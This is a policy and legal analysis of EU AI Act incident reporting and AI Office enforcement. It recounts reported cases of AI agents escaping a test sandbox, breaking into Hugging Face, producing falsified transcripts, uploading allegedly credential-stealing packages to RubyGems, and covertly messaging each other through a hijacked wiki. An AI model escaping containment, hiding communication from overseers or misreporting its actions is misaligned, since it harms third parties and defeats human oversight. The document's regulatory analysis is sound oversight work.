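The Safety and Security Model Report brings all this work together for the AI Office.

| Subject | What OpenAI has published | What the AI Office must receive |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | The four specified risks | How OpenAI identified and estimated each risk, including any others |
| Tests | Methods and results in the system card | All relevant results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation |
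| Decision to release | Tiers and decision-making process | A detailed justification, and the conditions under which it would no longer hold |
| Security | A general list of measures | The Security Goal, all measures and how they meet it |
| Next six months | No forecasts in the public framework | Plans for developing the model further, and expected changes in its abilities |

The samples are particularly useful because, if a company reports that its model failed to design a pathogen, the AI Office can check whether the model lacked the knowledge or just refused to answer. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research centre Simula, assesses how transparent and verifiable the system cards of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are, but reviewers like Simula have to work from what the companies choose to publish.

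Under the Code, a company must publish a summary of its framework and Model Report only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. OpenAI does not need the AI Office's approval to release a model. If it used the 15-day extension, people could have been using Astra for three weeks before the Office received the full report, although the Office would already have had an interim version with the main justification.

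### Monitoring after release, and how the chapter fits AI agents

Providers must keep monitoring a model after release, including in their own products. OpenAI checks for misaligned behaviour whenever customers use Astra with tools, for instance to browse the web or run code. If new evidence seriously undermines the case for releasing the model, the company must update its Model Report within a reasonable time. If the company's own change to the model requires an update, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

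On 29 September 2026, OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. OpenAI could argue that the model has not changed, because it describes dots as built on existing capabilities, but the Code also treats new tools and a material change in use as possible reasons for an update. An agent that runs all day has more opportunities to act unsupervised than a chatbot that waits for questions, so OpenAI should at least have considered a new assessment.

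OpenAI's rule for routine updates is looser than the Code's. Under the Code, a signatory can skip a six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and conditions of use have not changed since the last report. In its public framework, OpenAI says it can skip one if the model's *capabilities* have not *materially* changed. This matters for agents because new tools can make the same model much more dangerous.

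Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act is poorly suited to AI agents because it assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release and that each company's role is clear. The Safety and Security chapter is better suited to them because it treats autonomy, access to tools and collusion with other AI systems as possible sources of risk, and suggests ways to identify agents and monitor their interactions.

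But the chapter covers only systemic risks, and most agent failures are much smaller. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending machine and lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. The chapter would not require anyone to prevent that. If the Lyon company turned its screening tool into an agent built on Astra that rejected applicants by email, OpenAI would have to test the model with the kinds of tools such agents use, but not with the company's own instructions and database. The company would have to find any faults caused by its instructions or database, and it might not have access to the chain of thought that OpenAI monitors.

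## Reporting serious incidents: OpenAI's 2026 agent incidents and models still in testing

Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, took over a disused website and flooded a software registry with packages. OpenAI reported the break-in and apparently the website takeover, but not the registry incident. It is uncertain whether the AI Act required any of these reports, because the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cyberattacks and the Act exempts testing before a model is placed on the market.

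### What counts as a serious incident

Article 55(1)(c), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, requires these providers to track and document serious incidents. They must report the incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

The definition is in Article 3(49), which appears with the Act's other definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

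- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

An indirect link between a model and a serious harm is enough to require a report. If a hospital used another company's software built on GPT-6 Astra, and a nurse gave a fatal injection because the model got the dose wrong, OpenAI would have to report the death even if it had never dealt with the hospital.

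The category for fundamental rights probably covers only significant, large-scale interference with those rights. The Commission's draft guidance on the same definition for high-risk systems sets that limit and gives discriminatory recruitment software as an example, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. The Lyon company's screening tool would not cause a serious incident by rejecting one applicant unfairly, but it might by rejecting thousands because of where they lived.

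Legislators wrote the definition of a serious incident for AI systems and did not adapt it when they added the duties on models, as Bastians and Herbosch (2026) point out in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. A model that hacks into a computer network may therefore cause none of the listed harms. In its Guidelines, the Commission tries to close this gap by also counting "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure".

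### The Code's deadlines

Signatories of the Code must send a first report within a fixed number of days after they learn of their model's involvement. The deadlines also apply if they only have good reason to suspect that the model led to the harm.

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the copying of a model's weights out of a secure environment | 5 days |
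| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, infringement of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

A company has twice as long to report a death as a cyberattack, even though a death is the more serious harm. This is probably because an attack may still be going on, and an early warning could help other potential victims protect themselves.

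act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists what the first report must contain: the dates, the harm and the people affected, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the company's response and any recommendations to the authorities. A company that does not yet know something has to record that. It can add the analysis of root causes later, along with any related pattern of near misses that its monitoring has found.

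The company then sends an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. If it discovered a cyberattack on 1 March and resolved it on 1 May, its first report would be due by 6 March and its final one by 30 June. It must keep the records for at least five years.

The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, according to MLex (2025). Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A company that has not signed the Code must report "without undue delay" but has no fixed deadlines, though it would probably have to explain taking much longer than the Code allows signatories.

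Because the deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, a company that does not look for incidents has more time to report them. The Code partly prevents this. As the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) explains, signatories must follow media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and third parties a clear way to report incidents.

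### RubyGems, Hugging Face and the German wiki

In May 2026, OpenAI agents uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, a public registry from which programmers download software. Bastians and Herbosch write that some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials. Independent security researchers made the incident public on 11 September. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. It said it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not submitted a formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

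The most serious known case is the attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The agents had escaped from an isolated environment during an internal cybersecurity test. About 1,200 were involved, and some 700 of them took part in the attack. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released on 9 July, and others on IM1, an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office.

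Earlier in the year, OpenAI agents had also occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months, writing about 18,000 posts to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the activity. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, although its leadership had known for weeks.

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. TNW, citing Reuters, says Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that a report had arrived but would not say when OpenAI sent it. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the incident. A named official's confirmation is probably the better evidence, but without the date, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported it "without undue delay".

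| | RubyGems | Hugging Face | German wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Hundreds of packages on a public registry; alleged attempts to steal credentials | Break-in to part of the company's systems | Misuse of a disused site; nothing stolen and no measurable harm shown |
| Had OpenAI released the model? | Unclear | One released on 9 July, one unreleased | Unclear |
| When OpenAI learned of it | By 11 September | By 21 July | Weeks before 5 September |
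| Report to the AI Office | No | Yes | Yes, according to the Commission's spokesperson |
| Deadline in the Code | 5 days, if it was a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | None that clearly applies |

OpenAI's report on the RubyGems incident was due by 16 September if the incident was a serious cybersecurity breach and OpenAI first learned of it from the researchers. If OpenAI already knew in May, the deadline passed months earlier, when the reporting duty applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. OpenAI has also not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

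### Is a cyberattack a serious incident?

Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the Hugging Face attack was reportable, but only if the Act is read together with the Guidelines and the Code. Serious harm to property is the only harm in Article 3(49) that could plausibly apply, since Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law and nothing public suggests a serious enough violation of fundamental rights. But "property" in this definition seems to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none, so the Act, read literally, did not require a report.

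The Commission's extra category changes this only if it includes attacks *by* a model. A breach "related to the model" could mean only an attack on the provider, such as the theft of the model's weights. Bastians and Herbosch argue that the model can be the attacker, because the Commission's examples include "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment. The Code is clearer, because signatories must report a serious breach if their model's involvement directly or indirectly led to it.

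It is also unclear how bad a breach must be to count as serious. Bastians and Herbosch point to the number of agents, the fact that they got past the controls separating them from the internet and from each other, and the falsified transcripts some of them produced. These facts concern loss of control more than the damage to Hugging Face. Judging seriousness this way is reasonable if the aim is to warn the regulator about a dangerous model, but a company would struggle to apply this threshold under a five-day deadline.

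Their argument is strong against OpenAI, which promised to report cyberattacks when it signed the Code, but it would be weaker against a company that has not signed. Article 3(49) contains a closed list of harms, and the Guidelines are not binding, so a company facing a fine could argue that the Commission had added a harm that the legislators left out. Bastians and Herbosch reply that the EU's Court of Justice interprets provisions in light of their purpose, which here is to inform a regulator about risks it cannot see. The Court might agree, but it would have good reason to hesitate to widen a definition when a penalty depends on it.

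### Does the Act cover models still in testing?

A better definition would not help if the Act did not cover the model at all. Article 2(8), as amended in July 2026 and reproduced in *Article 2*, excludes a company's research, testing and development before it places the system or model on the market or puts it into service. The exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions". The definition of a GPAI model in Article 3(63) contains a similar exclusion.

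Other companies have also had incidents. A recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, partly by guessing credentials.

The Commission believes the Act can cover such cases. It says the systemic-risk duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement", as Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. It also told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's testing, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, called this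 "not enough for legal certainty".

The Act gives the Commission's lifecycle reading some support. Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. The duties to keep training records and to notify the Commission early also begin before release. As LexisNexis notes, the Commission acknowledges in its questions and answers that such duties relate to the development stage.

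However, these duties all apply to companies that place models on the market, and according to recital 97, the obligations should apply once a model is on the market. The provisions are most consistent if they require a company that releases a model to have also handled its development properly. This reading is much narrower than a rule covering every model in development.

This works well for training records, which a company can hand over after release, but badly for an incident report due within five days. Suppose a model escapes during testing in May and its developer plans to release it in the EU in September. Some authors think the developer must comply from the start and only enforcement has to wait for the launch. On that view, the developer should report in May, and the Commission could penalise it from September for failing to do so. But if the developer cancelled the release, the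 AI Office might never be able to enforce the duty, although the incident would be just as dangerous.

The exclusion of real-world testing seems to fit the attack better, because Hugging Face's servers were outside the laboratory, but the attack still does not match the definition in Article 3(57). That article defines real-world testing as the temporary testing of an AI *system* for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. OpenAI intended its test to be isolated, and it did not send its agents to Hugging Face to collect data on compliance. The attack was a failed laboratory test, which the definition does not mention.

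Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment. Breaking into another company arguably falls outside the exemption for testing, which would support his view, but the end of an exemption does not by itself bring a model within the Act. Under Article 2(1), the rules on models apply to providers that place them on the EU market, which means supplying them for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. OpenAI did not supply IM1 to Hugging Face in any ordinary sense.

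Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, traces the difficulty to the Act's origins in product law, which assumes that a company decides when its product reaches the market. Lagodinsky thinks the Act would need an update if the exemption covered models that escape. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry and a member of Ireland's AI Advisory Council, considers it "quite clear" that the Act is not enough to regulate frontier models. He complains mainly that the AI Office can do little more than impose fines. The Office can also request that a provider restrict or recall a model, but this would achieve little if the provider had never offered the model to anyone.

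### When a released model takes part

The best textual argument for a duty to report the Hugging Face attack depends on GPT-5.6 Sol. Article 2(8) exempts testing only *before* a model is placed on the market. OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, after the incident had started but before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI is unlikely to escape its duties by arguing that it was testing a version with weaker safeguards than its customers receive, because the Commission treats successive versions in one model's development as the same model. Bastians and Herbosch add that the Act itself requires adversarial testing, so lowering the safeguards for a test can hardly exempt a provider.

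They also argue that OpenAI had to include IM1 in its report, even though IM1, the main attacker, could not have triggered the duty on its own. This follows fairly naturally from the text, since Article 55(1)(c) requires "relevant information" about the incident, and a report that left out the model chiefly responsible would be of little use. Under both Article 3(49) and the Code, an indirect contribution from the released model is enough to trigger the duty.

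However, the result depends heavily on chance. If OpenAI had run the test with IM1 alone, or if the attack had ended on 8 July, this argument would have failed even though Hugging Face would have suffered the same break-in. A company could also reduce its exposure by using only unreleased models in its riskiest tests. Bastians and Herbosch therefore expect some future incidents may go unreported.

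### Models used only inside the company

Another route might cover IM1 without any help from Sol. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that the Act generally applies once a company starts using a model for its own work. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which studies the safety of AI models. His argument has three steps:

1. A company puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system "for own use in the Union" (Article 3(11)).
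2. When a provider builds its own model into a system that it puts into service, the model counts as placed on the market (recital 97).
3. Companies almost always connect the models they use internally to tools, files and permissions, which makes them part of a system.

If OpenAI's staff in Ireland used a coding agent built on an unreleased model, that model would already be subject to Chapter V. The period before release can be long. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release.

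Pistillo adds that, under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover a company's internal systems if they used narrow models, but not if they used general-purpose ones, which are usually more capable and dangerous. California's frontier law avoids the problem by expressly mentioning internal use.

The words "in the Union" are a serious limit. If only engineers in San Francisco used the agent, OpenAI would not have put it into service in the EU. Pistillo also relies on Article 2(1)(c), which covers systems operated abroad if their output is used in the EU. That might apply if the engineers sent the agent's research results to colleagues in Ireland. But this provision concerns AI systems, so applying it would not by itself show that the model is on the EU market.

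The exception for purely internal processes is no obstacle to Pistillo's reading, because it never covers the most capable models.

A developer might instead rely on Article 2(6), which exempts models that a company has "specifically developed" and put into use for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Since the Act does not define scientific research, Pistillo borrows two tests from REACH, the EU's law on chemicals:

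- **Scale:** REACH treats research as scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year. The closest equivalent in AI is a small, contained experiment.
- **Purpose:** Research aimed at developing or improving a product does not count as scientific.

By these tests, a model that researchers train to misbehave so they can study it would be exempt, but an agent that improves the training of the company's next commercial model would not be.

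Pistillo admits that neither test is entirely satisfactory. Some purely scientific projects are enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider, and a discovery made out of curiosity may end up in the next product. But the words "specifically" and "sole purpose" are strict, so a general-purpose model that a company uses for many kinds of work would rarely qualify, even if some of that work was scientific.

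His reading would still not settle the Hugging Face case. Article 2(8) exempts testing done before a company puts a model to use internally. The exemption would still apply if OpenAI was only evaluating IM1, but it would probably have ended if OpenAI's staff in the EU were already using the model in their work. The AI Office would therefore have to find out how OpenAI used IM1 before the test, which is easier to establish than whether an escape amounts to entering the market.

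### Misbehaviour without measurable harm

Even if the Act covered every model, none of the Code's deadlines would clearly apply to the German wiki incident, because the agents stole nothing and nobody has shown that they caused measurable harm. But OpenAI called the incident misalignment, meaning that the agents behaved in ways it had not intended. An AI Office concerned about loss of control would want to know that the agents had set up their own communication channel and used it unnoticed for weeks.

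The Code already has two ways for this kind of information to reach the AI Office, but both are limited. A company has to report data on near misses only if they seem connected to a serious incident. The duty to update the Model Report after serious new evidence could also cover a case like the wiki, but the company decides whether the evidence is serious enough, and the update has no fixed deadline.

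Bastians and Herbosch propose that the AI Office amend the Guidelines to confirm that attacks by a model are reportable, and to include near misses that indicate a material increase in systemic risk. They would also include cases where another risk specified in the Code, such as loss of control or harmful manipulation, materialises or materially increases. They think the Act's current wording may already allow this. This reading is easier to accept for a model that has escaped its developer's control than for a near miss, because Article 3(49) requires an incident that leads to harm.

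Their threshold for near misses also leaves a lot to the company's judgment. OpenAI could have decided that 18,000 posts on an abandoned website did not materially increase any risk. The Institute for Law & AI prefers rules based on observable events, and has recommended that California make companies report every case in which a model circumvents its developer's controls, whether or not anyone is harmed. Such a rule is easier to apply but could produce a very large number of reports. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra looked for a way past a barrier 19% of the time, and the AI Office would learn little from a separate report on each attempt.

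A narrower rule could require a report whenever a model takes unintended actions on computer systems outside the company. It would cover the RubyGems, Hugging Face and wiki incidents but leave out most failed tests, and companies would not have to estimate the harm first. Article 3(49) contains no such rule, so legislators would probably have to amend the Act to make it binding, though the next version of the Code could include it for signatories.

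For models that never reach the market, Bastians and Herbosch suggest requiring a report if an incident has a substantial and foreseeable impact in the EU. They are not sure the current Act supports this. Such a rule would cover an attack by IM1 alone on a European company.

### Encouraging companies to report

Bastians and Herbosch also want to make reporting more attractive. In aviation, people who report safety incidents can be protected from sanctions, and the EU could do the same for AI companies. A milder version would need only new guidance. The AI Office would promise to treat providers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and to monitor them more closely instead of fining them.

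Full protection would be risky with so few providers. A company that caused an incident by testing a dangerous model carelessly could avoid a fine by reporting it promptly. Under the milder version, the Commission could still penalise the bad testing while being lenient about an incomplete or slightly late report. Regnier's comment that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" suggests that the Commission will also look at what a company intends to do about the problem.

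On 16 September OpenAI voluntarily published a framework for disclosing misalignment more quickly, along with several further cases. It has also called for common global standards. These steps are useful, but OpenAI can change its framework whenever it likes, and its competitors don't have to follow it.

Even with better rules and incentives, a company cannot report an incident it has not detected. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems before OpenAI did, and independent researchers uncovered both the wiki and RubyGems incidents. The AI Office may therefore learn more from checking how well providers monitor their agents during testing than from shortening the reporting deadlines. It could also let researchers and victims report to it directly, since at present they may have to tell the company first and rely on it to pass the information on.

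## The first enforcement letters: what the AI Office asked and what it can do

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. It asked developers of the most advanced models about safety and security, and more than 30 companies about copyright. In the autumn it also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped from their test environments. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, ask the provider to withdraw or recall it, and impose a fine. It had not publicly taken any of these steps by early December, and the AI Office may not have enough staff to take many of them.

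### What the August letters asked

The letters had the heading "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. He had found the Office very cooperative until then. In his view, the letters show that the Office now expects providers to have checked whether the rules cover them, prepared their documentation, and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply.

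Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, described two sets of questions to Euractiv.

| | Safety and security | Copyright and transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Some developers of the most advanced models | More than 30 AI companies |
| Reason for choosing them | Their models fall under the systemic-risk duties in Article 55 | They had not published a training-data summary, or had not answered informal questions about copyright |
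| Questions | How they stop people or an AI from stealing the model; how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with the advice; how they monitor use after release | How they comply with EU copyright rules |

The security questions also covered whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape, according to a speech by Virkkunen quoted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

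The Commission has not named the recipients. They are in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Borak reports "more than 30" for all the letters, whereas Euractiv reports it for the copyright letters alone, so the two groups of recipients probably overlap. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they had received one. Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them, so a company that received no letter in August could still have been under scrutiny.

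Article 91 requires every request to set a deadline, but the Commission has published neither the deadlines nor the answers. ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent all published training-data summaries between August and December. The copyright letters may have prompted these summaries, but so may the start of enforcement or the release of new models.

AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step to a possible formal investigation. Receiving a letter does not mean the Commission suspects a company of breaking the law, but a company that had already ignored informal questions about copyright had more reason to worry.

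### The questions about escaped models

OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about their incidents. The Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

The Commission later confirmed that it had sent requests to both companies. It asked them about every time a model had breached containment, whether this had affected the EU, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment and safety and security practices (European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). According to an article summarised by Uuk, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The article describes the questions as additional, so they may be a second round.

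The first of these questions is much broader than the duty to report serious incidents. That duty may not cover what happened with RubyGems or the German wiki. Article 91 has no threshold of harm and lets the Commission ask for any information it needs to assess whether a provider complies with the Act, which could include information about failed escapes and near misses.

A company could object that the Act does not cover models still in testing, so the Commission does not need information about them. That objection is weaker when the Commission is asking about risk assessment, because OpenAI and Anthropic both have advanced models on the market, and a similar model's behavior in a test is plainly relevant to the risks of those models.

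### From a request to a recall

The Commission's enforcement powers increase in severity.

| Power | When the Commission can use it | What it can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | It needs the information to assess compliance | Documentation or further information by a deadline |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The information is insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk | Access to the model, including its source code |
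| Measures (Article 93) | Where necessary and appropriate | Compliance with the basic duties, safeguards against a systemic risk, or restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Fine (Article 101) | The provider has broken the rules intentionally or negligently, or has failed to comply with one of the demands above | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The heading on the August letters recalls the distinction in EU competition law between a "simple request" and a formal decision. Under that law, a company may leave a simple request unanswered, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. If the Commission repeats the request in a formal decision, the company has to answer. Euractiv describes a similar sequence under the AI Act, in which a company risks a fine for silence only after a second request. However, Article 91 does not mention two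 kinds of request, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with any request made under Article 91, so the Act's wording does not protect a company that ignores the first letter.

The AI Office can evaluate a model through its API or by other technical means, and can appoint independent experts to help. For GPT-6 Astra, the Office could ask for the version with the fewest safeguards and repeat OpenAI's own safety tests.

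**Measures.** The Commission can request safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern.

If the Commission restricted GPT-5, OpenAI might have to switch off some functions or limit who could use them. After a withdrawal, OpenAI would stop offering the model to new customers. A recall would also cut off existing customers, including the Lyon company, whose screening tool would stop working until it found another model. Because a recall would harm thousands of customers who had done nothing wrong, the Commission would hesitate to order one, and OpenAI knows this.

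Nevertheless, on 11 September Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

A provider can avoid this by offering commitments. If OpenAI promised to monitor every agent it tests and to cut off internet access during cybersecurity exercises, the Commission could make the promise legally binding and close that part of the case. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by changing their conduct without admitting a breach. He thinks early commitments could produce results without years of litigation, but only if they contain more than vague assurances.

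### Calculating the maximum fine

The Commission could fine a model provider that had a worldwide turnover of €20 billion last year up to €600 million, because the maximum is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

| Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €40 million | €1.2 million | €15 million |
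| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |
| €300 billion | €9 billion | €9 billion |

The last row is close to Christoph's example of Alphabet, Google's parent company, which he says could be fined more than €9 billion.

Christoph mistakenly gives a lower ceiling of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for companies that refuse to provide information or access to a model. Article 101 lists both refusals alongside breaches of the main duties, with the same ceiling of 3% or €15 million. The lower figures come from Article 99, which covers misleading information given to national authorities and to the bodies that certify high-risk systems. The company in the example would therefore risk €600 million by refusing to answer, not €200 million. Under the lower ceiling, a provider with something serious to hide might pay less by refusing than by disclosing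 it.

The fine would probably be well below the maximum. The Commission must keep it proportionate and consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the company has made, including under the Code. For the company with a turnover of €40 million, the maximum is more than a third of a year's revenue, which would be hard to justify for a late training-data summary.

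To impose a fine under the AI Act, the Commission also has to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face, but that would not be a complete defence, because negligence is enough. In Soares's article, the Brussels researcher Gianmarco Gori asks whether it is enough for a company to say it did not want something to happen, or whether regulators should look at what it did to prevent it. For fines under the Act, regulators have to look at what the company did to prevent it.

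### Alerts, complaints and whistleblowers

The scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk tier. An alert is grounds for an evaluation, so the Office can examine the model without first showing that the provider's documents were inadequate. The panel can also ask for information about a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, but the Commission sends the request to the provider.

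National authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers if they need help with a case. A French authority investigating bias in the Lyon company's screening tool could make such a request if the bias seemed to come from GPT-5.

Article 89 gives downstream providers the right to complain. If OpenAI refused to explain the limitations of GPT-5, the Lyon company could complain to the AI Office, stating the facts, which provision it thought OpenAI had broken and why. Authors and publishers do not have this right, even though two of the four basic duties exist largely for their benefit. They can still give the Office information, and Mätzler reports that the Office has launched a general complaint tool and a separate channel for downstream providers.

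The Office has also opened a whistleblower tool. It may be the most useful of these channels, because a developer's own staff often know about an incident well before the public, as OpenAI's leadership did with the German wiki. EU law protects whistleblowers against retaliation, but an engineer in San Francisco could struggle to enforce that protection against an American employer.

### Foreign providers and their representatives

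Most of the leading developers are outside the EU, and Article 54 requires them to appoint a representative in the EU before they release a model there. The representative checks that the provider has prepared its technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's requests. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the arrangement and tell the Office why.

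The AI Office can therefore write to a developer in Shenzhen at an address in Dublin. But only the provider is liable for fines under Article 101, and the Commission may struggle to collect one from a company with no assets in Europe. Its best threat against such a company is to block its access to the European market. Even that threat is weak for openly released models, because the Commission cannot effectively recall them.

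### The companies' rights of defence

Before fining a company, the Commission must tell it the preliminary findings and let it respond. Article 94 also gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product supervision, under which a company normally has at least ten working days to comment before an authority takes a measure against it. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

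According to Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, a draft implementing regulation would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years in total. For example, if a company gave a misleading answer on 1 October 2026, the Commission would have until 1 October 2031 to fine it. Taking one of those steps on 1 October 2030 would move the deadline to 1 October 2035, and further steps could extend it to 1 October 2036 at the latest.

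Ten years is a long time in AI, and a company might have to defend a decision about a model it retired years earlier. But the Commission might need several years to establish what happened inside an AI company, particularly if the company concealed it. The Code already requires signatories to keep documentation for ten years, so at least the main records should still exist.

Under the draft, a company would see the Commission's file only through outside advisers. This restriction is reasonable because the file may contain a competitor's trade secrets or details that identify a whistleblower, but it could make a technical case harder to defend. If the dispute were about whether an evaluation had drawn out a model's full abilities, the engineers who built the model would be best able to challenge the method, but they would not be allowed to read the evidence.

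### 36 staff and a panel of 60

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 of the Office's 140 staff were working on AI safety in June.

The drafters of the Code's safety chapter expected at most 15 companies to have systemic-risk duties. If there are 15, the unit has between two and three people for each. They have to read the company's framework and Model Reports, follow up on incidents, and test models that the developer's own staff may have spent months evaluating. The drafters wanted 100 people for this work. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

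The Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and evaluation, and since June it has been able to consult the 60 members of the scientific panel. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists their areas of expertise, which include capability evaluation, cyber risks and the measurement of computing power. Yoshua Bengio, who helped to draft the Code, is a member of the panel.

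The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, self-improving AI and the difficulty of monitoring models, and then contributed questions to the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. But most members work at universities and serve as advisers, so the panel cannot make up for a shortage of full-time staff. Christoph adds that few independent evaluators anywhere are qualified to assess frontier models. The developers compete for the same people and can usually pay them more.

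The Office can be effective with fewer staff than a developer has, because it can ask a precise question and leave the company to do the work of answering it, at the risk of a fine for a misleading reply. This is how 36 people could send more than 30 letters in one week. Checking the answers takes much more effort, and the staff shortage is likely to show at that stage.

### Are the powers enough?

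AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports the Commission's argument that the Act obliges companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of huge fines or even bans. When AI company leaders called in September for slower development, a Commission spokesperson replied that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards, according to Soares.

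Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agrees about the AI Office's powers but disagrees about its ability to use them. He wants the Commission to give the Office political backing, money and technical expertise so that it can act immediately. Risto Uuk says the information requests are a necessary first step but are not enough on their own to enforce the Act.

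Campaigners made a more specific demand in November in an open letter to EU leaders, with support from two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, they asked the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines where necessary. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. This is the stronger of the two demands, because fining a company quickly on the basis of its own figures would achieve little if the figures were wrong.

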